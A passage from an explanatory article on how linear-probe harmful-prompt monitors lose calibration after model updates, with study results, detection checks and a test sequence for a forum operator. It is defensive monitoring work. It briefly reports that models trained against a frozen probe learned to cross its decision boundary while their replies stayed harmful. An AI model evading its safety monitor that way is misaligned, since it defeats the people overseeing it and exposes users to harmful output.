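The damage was largest after 25 steps of fine-tuning with every dataset, although Shire and Kim had predicted that it would grow, or at least not shrink, from 25 to 100 to 400 steps. An operator therefore can't assume that a brief round of fine-tuning is harmless.

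With both datasets, fine-tuning moved the features of harmless prompts almost at right angles to the probe's weights, but the safety data moved them further and slightly more towards the harmful side. After 25 steps with the safety data, PKU-SafeRLHF, the average movement had a length of 51, in standard deviations of the features, and a cosine of 0.041 with the probe's direction. The movement along that direction was about 51 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1. With Alpaca, it was 29 × (−0.0013) ≈ −0.04. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a long enough movement can shift the scores a lot even if it is nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction.

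Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts towards the side the probe associates with harm, though they offer this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause. If they are right, an update meant to make the assistant safer may be particularly likely to make an old probe flag harmless prompts.

### Mean and spread

Shire and Kim also asked how much of the change in false positives comes from two simple properties of the harmless scores, their mean and their spread. Their *two-moment model* takes each score x from before the update and moves it to

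x_new = μ₁ + (x − μ₀)·s₁/s₀

Here μ₀ and s₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and s₁ are the same quantities after it. The modelled false-positive rate is the share of the new scores above the old threshold.

For example, suppose the scores for harmless inputs are normally distributed, and their mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and their standard deviation from 1 to 1.25. The threshold of 2.326 is now (2.326 − 0.5)/1.25 = 1.46 standard deviations above the mean, so the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 7.2%. The change in the mean alone would raise it to 3.4%, and the change in standard deviation alone to 3.1%.

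In Phase 2, they applied the two-moment model, which uses both the mean and the spread, to seven layers for each of nine updates. It matched the real change in the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of these 63 cases, compared with 73% for a model that used only the mean. Many of the cases were easy because the rate had hardly changed. In the 22 cases where it had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-moment model matched 77% and the mean-only model 41%. A uniform shift is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the spread also matters.

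The model can explain the damage but can't predict it, because the mean and spread of the harmless scores must be measured after the update. It also doesn't explain why an update changes the mean and spread.

Shire and Kim also ran the refit test, training new probes on the updated models. The median change in AUROC was only +0.002, so the failures came mainly from the old threshold. A more complex probe, with a hidden layer, still failed closed in seven of the nine Phase 1 comparisons.

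Deliberately training a model against a probe can cause the same kind of shift. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, models trained against a frozen probe learned to move their internal states across its decision boundary. The harmful feature stayed linearly encoded, and most of the models' replies remained harmful.

### Updates that also damage the ranking

An update can lower AUROC if it shifts harmful and harmless scores by different amounts. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(3, 1), suppose only the harmful scores drop by 1. The false-positive rate stays at 1%. Detection falls to 37%, as it did when every score dropped, but AUROC now falls too, from 0.983 to 0.921.

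In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found many cases where probes performed worse after the model changed. Duan trained linear probes for four tasks on two instruct models, then applied them to versions that had been quantised (stored with less precise numbers to save memory) or fine-tuned with LoRA. QLoRA combines the two by fine-tuning a quantised model. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a big drop, and called a probe unusable if its AUROC ended below 0.70.

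| Update | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to preserve the features that the probes use. Merging the LoRA matrices into the original weights made almost no difference, which suggests that the change in weights caused the damage, not the way the software applies it.

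How often probes had big drops also depended on the task. Probes for private information had them in 57% of cases, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests that a model should refuse. Duan suggests that fine-tuning displaces small details, such as the presence of a telephone number, more easily than broad distinctions such as harmfulness. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove private information, so it may have altered the features that the privacy probes read.

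The probes for harmful requests degraded mainly after safety-related fine-tuning, which fits Shire and Kim's result. But the refusal probes stayed fairly stable even when fine-tuning targeted refusals, so training a behaviour doesn't always damage the probe that monitors it.

A small fall in AUROC can also come with a large fall in detection at a strict threshold. For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. Duan doesn't report how the false-positive rate changed at the old threshold, so we can't tell from the study how often the probes failed closed.

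The percentages describe 2,520 cases, but these come from only 84 combinations of model, task and update, each with six layers and five training samples. The cases include layers a developer wouldn't choose, whereas Shire and Kim's AUROC figures describe the layer that worked best before each update. In other layers, they found AUROC falls of up to 0.106. This difference in the choice of layers may account for part of the gap between the two studies. The models, fine-tuning data and method of combining tokens also differed, and Shire and Kim say they can't explain why their LoRA versions lost so much less AUROC than Duan's.

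Duan also trained new probes on the updated models in a sample of cases where AUROC had fallen. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so even in these cases the updates had mostly moved the information instead of erasing it.

### Which stage of training does the damage?

Instruct models usually go through several training stages, and developers of open models such as OLMo publish a version from each. In Shire and Kim's comparisons, supervised fine-tuning of the OLMo-2 base model multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, while each of the two later stages changed it by only 5 or 6%. In Tülu 3, another model family, two later stages lowered the rate by about 22% and 10%.

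The OLMo-2 base model was given plain text and its successor was given chat-formatted text, so formatting could account for part of the first jump. But other studies of OLMo models also found the main change at this step. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe at each stage to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The base model's probe pointed about 44° away from the later ones in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one, while the later probes were within 4° of each other. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the accuracy of a different kind of probe jumped from 79% to 95% at SFT and then levelled off.

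Shire and Kim also describe two anonymous studies of safety probes that were under review at the time. By their account, *Fighting the Drift* found that most of the gap between old and retrained probes appears after the supervised stage. They report that *The Base Case* found that the probes' rankings hold up after an update, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate drifts. The threshold reportedly drifts less when the update starts from a model that has already had such training.

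This is somewhat reassuring for the forum's operator, who would normally replace one instruct model with another. But the Mistral update that halved detection also replaced one instruct model with another. Two versions with the same name and size may come from separate training runs, and the small later steps in OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 are a poor guide to that kind of change.

### Why simulated noise and real updates disagree

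*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) gives evidence against one possible explanation, that real updates move representations less than the simulation did. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them to successors, including *distilled* models, which had learned from reasoning written by a stronger model. Distillation moved the representations of individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38°, a range that includes the 31° of Sahoo and colleagues' noise. Yet the AUROC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.011 in any of the four distilled models.

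A better explanation is that real updates move similar prompts together. In the example with N(0, 1) and N(3, 1), adding 2 to every score leaves the AUROC at 0.983. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers it to 0.83, because each prompt moves by a different random amount and many pairs change order. The simulated noise could move two nearly identical prompts in unrelated directions, whereas a real update runs both through the same new weights, so they usually move in much the same way.

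A linear probe's output also stays the same when representations move perpendicular to its weights. Tsatsos measured how far distillation rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one, and found angles of 30° to 35°. A simple model in which this rotation is the only cause of loss predicts that the old probe should keep 82% to 86% of the separation between the two classes. It kept 88% to 98%, which suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it is based on only four models. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one separating long prompts from short ones, rotated by similar amounts.

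Tsatsos concludes from AUROC that probes can be reused after distillation in these model families. The results at a fixed threshold are less encouraging. On another set of prompts that sound harmful but are benign, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

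## Which checks detect a failing safety classifier

After an update, the forum's operator needs to know whether her old probe and threshold still work. She can judge any check she runs by its *hit rate*, the share of damaged cases it flags, and its *clearance rate*, the share of undamaged cases it passes.

Shire and Kim measured both rates on the seven updates in their first phase. They tested probes at many layers of each model, which gave 156 cases, and called a case damaged if the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. On average over random splits of the data, about 103 of the 156 cases were damaged.

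| Check | What it compares before and after the update | Hit rate | Clearance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC rule | AUROC on labelled prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate | Mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count | Number of the same prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Whole distribution of the same scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

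The AUROC rule, which uses Duan's limits (a fall of 0.05 or a final value below 0.70), flagged only two of the 156 cases. The operator learns almost nothing when the rule passes a case, because about 66% of the passed cases were damaged, about the same share as among all the cases. The rule would do better on updates that damage the ranking, such as many of those in Duan's study.

An alarm's reliability depends on how often updates do damage. If only one update in ten did damage, about half the alarms from the estimated-rate check would be false, as would about 81% of those from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

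These rates have no confidence intervals, and layers of the same model aren't independent trials. The hit rate also varied between updates, and for Qwen2.5 the estimated-rate check found only about one in three damaged layers. Its hit rate over all the comparisons was 86% at the one layer per probe that a developer would have chosen. It did better on the models that Shire and Kim fine-tuned themselves, with a hit rate of 96% and a clearance rate of 99%. The AUROC rule's hit rate on those models was 4%.

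### Estimating the false-positive rate

The estimated-rate check uses the harmless prompts that the operator set her threshold on, so she doesn't need new labels. It has four steps:

1. Run the stored prompts through the old model and record the mean μ₀ and standard deviation s₀ of the probe's scores.
2. Run the same prompts through the new model, with the probe unchanged, and record μ₁ and s₁.
3. For each model, calculate how many standard deviations the threshold T lies above the mean, and find the share of a normal distribution beyond that point.
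4. Divide the new share by the old one.

As a formula, with Φ as before for the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value:

G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/s₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/s₀)]

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0 and the old scores have a mean of −7 and a standard deviation of 3. The threshold is then 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.98% of a normal distribution lies beyond it. If the update changes the mean to −6 and the standard deviation to 3.5, the threshold is only 1.71 standard deviations above the mean, and 4.3% lies beyond it. G is 4.3 / 0.98, or about 4.4, so the probe has probably failed closed.

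The operator could instead count how many stored prompts score above the threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, only about ten of 1,000 prompts score above it, and chance alone typically changes this count by about three. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores. With only 200 stored prompts, the estimate separated damaged from undamaged cases better than the count did.

The estimate is imperfect because real scores don't follow a normal curve exactly. In eight of Shire and Kim's nine first-phase comparisons, the highest 1% of harmless scores after the update started at a higher score than a normal curve would predict. Both checks use the same scores, so the operator can run them together with almost no extra work.

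The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which give the share of scores below each possible value. It responds to changes anywhere in the scores, including far below the threshold. If every score rises by 0.2 standard deviations, for example, the largest gap is about 0.08, which is above the alarm level of about 0.06 for the usual 5% test on two sets of 1,000 scores. Yet the same shift raises the false-positive rate only from 1% to 1.7%, which is less than double. This sensitivity explains why the test finds nearly all the damage but also raises an alarm in almost half of the undamaged cases.

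### Why similarity and confidence mislead

A probe can fail even when the new model's representations closely resemble the old ones. Shire and Kim measured the resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity score that Park used to compare his city models, which has a maximum of 1. After the update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, CKA was at least 0.993 in every layer, but false positives had more than tripled. CKA was at least 0.918 in the Mistral update that did the most damage.

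CKA subtracts each model's average representation before it compares them. If an update adds the same vector to every prompt's representation, CKA stays at exactly 1, but the probe's scores can all move towards the threshold. CKA also covers every direction in the representation, so it can stay high even when the one direction a linear probe depends on has changed.

The probe's mean confidence is no better at detecting failure. In the simulation by Sahoo and colleagues, it fell only slightly while accuracy dropped to about chance. Among predictions made with 90% confidence, only 56% were right.

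Mean confidence can even rise when a probe fails open. Suppose 99% of prompts are harmless, and the probe assigns a 10% probability of harm to each harmless prompt and 80% to each harmful one. With a threshold of 50%, its mean confidence in its answers is 89.9%. If an update halves every probability, the harmless prompts get 5% and the harmful ones 40%. The probe now misses every harmful prompt, but its mean confidence has risen to 94.7%.

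Shire and Kim also tested a more refined measure, average thresholded confidence. It detected only 47.9% of the damaged cases but raised fewer false alarms than the estimated-rate check. It was slightly better at ranking damaged cases above undamaged ones, so a different alarm level might make it more useful.

### What only labels for each category reveal

None of the checks on harmless prompts can detect a failure that affects only harmful prompts. AUROC uses harmful prompts, but it usually pools all categories of harm. Suppose a probe covers ten equally common categories and has an AUROC of 0.983 in each. If prompts in one category start to score just like harmless ones, that category's AUROC falls to 0.5, but the pooled AUROC falls by only 0.048, which is within the AUROC rule's limit of 0.05.

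Like Δm, the mean detection rate can hide a single failure. If the probe catches 95% of harmful prompts in nine categories and 40% in the tenth, the mean is still 89.5%. If the failing category makes up only 1% of the test prompts, the pooled detection rate drops only from 95% to 94.45%.

In one of Shire and Kim's experiments, probes lost detection in a single category. Neither the AUROC rule nor the estimated-rate check flagged the loss, but testing with labelled prompts for each category revealed it. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary updates have this effect. Shire and Kim chose the per-category check only after measuring the losses, so it still needs an independent test. They had between 47 and 99 labelled prompts per category, enough to detect the large losses but not to measure them precisely.

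The standard error of a detection rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a measured rate of 70%, it is 6.5 percentage points with 50 prompts and 1.4 points with 1,000, so the result from 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 83%. Collecting 1,000 prompts in each of ten categories would require 10,000 labelled examples of harm, which is probably more than the forum can obtain.

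She can learn more from a small set of prompts by comparing the old and new decisions on each one. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* does this for language models' knowledge, counting the answers that were right before further training and wrong afterwards. The paper warns that averages over a whole task mix these losses with gains and can hide large changes.

Suppose the probe caught 35 of 50 prompts in one category before the update and catches 27 now. If the two results came from different sets of prompts, the drop of 16 points would have a standard error of nearly 10 points and could easily be chance. If they came from the same prompts, the probe might now miss nine that it used to catch and catch one that it used to miss. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

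With ten categories, though, a split like that could occur by chance in at least one about a fifth of the time, so the operator should confirm the loss on new prompts from that category before acting on it.

### Repairing the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator runs her stored harmless prompts through the new model and chooses the threshold that flags 1% of them. In the nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

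Setting a new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. After the worst Mistral update, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts with its new threshold, compared with 39.6% before the update. Detection was also below its old level when Shire and Kim tested this update on a second dataset. In the other seven comparisons, it was close to its old level or higher.

The precision of a new threshold depends on the number of stored prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the false-positive rate has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points, so it will usually be between 0.4% and 1.6%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used only 100 prompts to reset the threshold of a probe on a fine-tuned Llama model. With a 5% target, the false-positive rate on other harmless prompts was between 4% and 9%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy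 on harmful prompts and its accuracy on harmless prompts, rose from 0.602 to 0.713.

The stored prompts must be harmless and resemble the ones the operator originally used. If ten harmful prompts with very high scores get into a set of 1,000, they use up the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold rises above every harmless prompt's score. When Shire and Kim tested such a set, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The operator therefore has to control who can add to the set.

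Live traffic is a poor substitute because its share of harmful prompts changes. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at a fixed percentile of recent traffic scores. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5%, the probe caught only 21% to 32% of the harmful prompts.

Resetting the threshold also can't help if the probe no longer ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) shows this with probes moved between two benchmarks, not between model versions. Resetting the threshold brought the false-positive rate to about 5%, which was guaranteed because the same harmless examples were used to set and test the threshold. But the probes caught only 6% to 14% of hazards on average. Even with the best threshold, chosen using the test labels, they caught at most 15%, compared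 with 34% to 89% for probes trained on the new benchmark.

### Realigning or refitting the probe

*Realignment* keeps the old probe unchanged and converts the new model's representations into the old model's. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map A from each new representation h to the corresponding old one. The probe then takes A·h as input instead of h. The operator needs the old model, or at least its stored representations of those prompts.

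Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update. It repaired all 111 that needed repair, by Duan's standard. For the probes that detect private information, AUROC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15, and realignment restored it almost exactly to its original value of about 0.855. Fitting the map to mismatched pairs of prompts made the probes worse, so the improvement came from real correspondences between the models.

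However, the standard was lenient. A repair counted as a success if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, regardless of the false-positive rate at the old threshold. When Shire and Kim measured that rate, it was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one type of map and in 13 with another. An operator who realigns her probe therefore still has to check the threshold.

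Developers can also design a probe to work on several models from the start. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each text by its similarity to a set of reference texts, which should mean much the same thing in any model. On one dataset, such a probe caught 82.0% of harmful examples at a 10% false-positive rate on its original model, but only 55.4% on another model. Calibration raised the second figure to 63.5%. Switching models reduced this detection rate more than it reduced AUROC.

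Refitting the probe recovered nearly all the lost AUROC in Duan's sample, but it requires labeled prompts. The new probe's scores have their own scale, so the operator also has to set a new threshold, using prompts held out from training.

Sahoo and colleagues recommend retraining safety classifiers after every update. This would have been unnecessary in Shire and Kim's main comparisons, where a new probe ranked prompts hardly any better than the old one and a new threshold fixed the false-positive rate. But Duan's results show that some fine-tuned models need more than a new threshold. It makes sense to reset the threshold first and retrain only if detection is still too low.

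### Harmless prompts that sound dangerous

XSTest exposed the over-flagging after the Phi-3 update. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Shire and Kim applied their old probes and thresholds to both sets.

| Update | All harmless prompts flagged, after ÷ before | XSTest safe prompts flagged, after ÷ before | XSTest unsafe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
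| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 2.18 | 55% → 59% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 2.42 | 54% → 57% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.22 | 2.72 | 40% → 57% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.87 | 10.40 | 46% → 96% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 0.27 | 47% → 16% |

With Qwen, the overall false-positive rate barely changed after the update, but the probe flagged 2.4 times as many safe XSTest prompts. Resetting the threshold would presumably change little, because the overall rate was already close to its target. The update also changed the default text that surrounds each prompt, so the model's new weights may not be the only cause. The input format also changed with OLMo-2, but not with Phi.

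After the worst Mistral update, a probe at one of the middle layers flagged 48% of the safe XSTest prompts, up from 5%, and 90% of the unsafe ones, up from 42%.

Other safety systems have the same problem. In *Safe Transformer* (2026), a language model with a built-in safety classifier refused 99.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and programming, but raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 12% without a defence to about 21% and 28%. Ordinary harmless prompts are therefore a poor guide to how a classifier treats harmless prompts that sound alarming.

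XSTest covers many topics with few prompts on each, so the forum needs its own version, with messages such as "this homework is killing me" and posts by people who have recovered from self-harm.

### A test sequence for a backbone update

Duan recommends testing probes after any fine-tuning, and at least spot-checking them after quantisation. For operators with many probes, he also trained a model to predict which ones will lose the most AUROC. On kinds of update that weren't in its training data, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the real changes, compared with 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. The model can help an operator decide which probes to test first, but it doesn't predict whether a threshold will fail.

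The forum's operator has only one probe, so she can run the whole sequence below before she switches users to the new version. Some steps are better supported than others, and none of these studies tested the full sequence.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Before the update, save at least 1,000 harmless prompts from real use, labelled harmful prompts for each category, and the probe's scores on all of them. | Evidence that the later checks need these prompts; judgement on how many to save |
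| 2. Run the harmless prompts through the new version in the format that users' prompts will have. Count those above the threshold and calculate G. | Evidence from the hit and clearance rates |
| 3. If the count or G shows that the false-positive rate has doubled or halved, re-set the threshold. | Evidence that this restores the rate; judgement on how large a change to accept |
| 4. Measure AUROC, and detection at the threshold now in use, on the labelled prompts. | Evidence that fine-tuning can damage the ranking and that a new threshold can't repair it |
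| 5. Compare old and new decisions prompt by prompt within each category, and confirm any loss on new prompts. | Limited evidence from one experiment; judgement on how much loss to accept |
| 6. Test harmless prompts that sound dangerous, from XSTest and from the forum. | Evidence that the overall rate can hide over-flagging; judgement on how much is tolerable |
| 7. If detection or over-flagging is still unacceptable, refit the probe with labels that cover the problem, set a new threshold and repeat the tests from step 2. | Evidence that refitting restores AUROC; judgement that it will also fix a single category or over-flagging |
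| 8. Move a small share of users first, keep the old version available, and investigate any sharp rise or fall in the share of prompts flagged. | Judgement |
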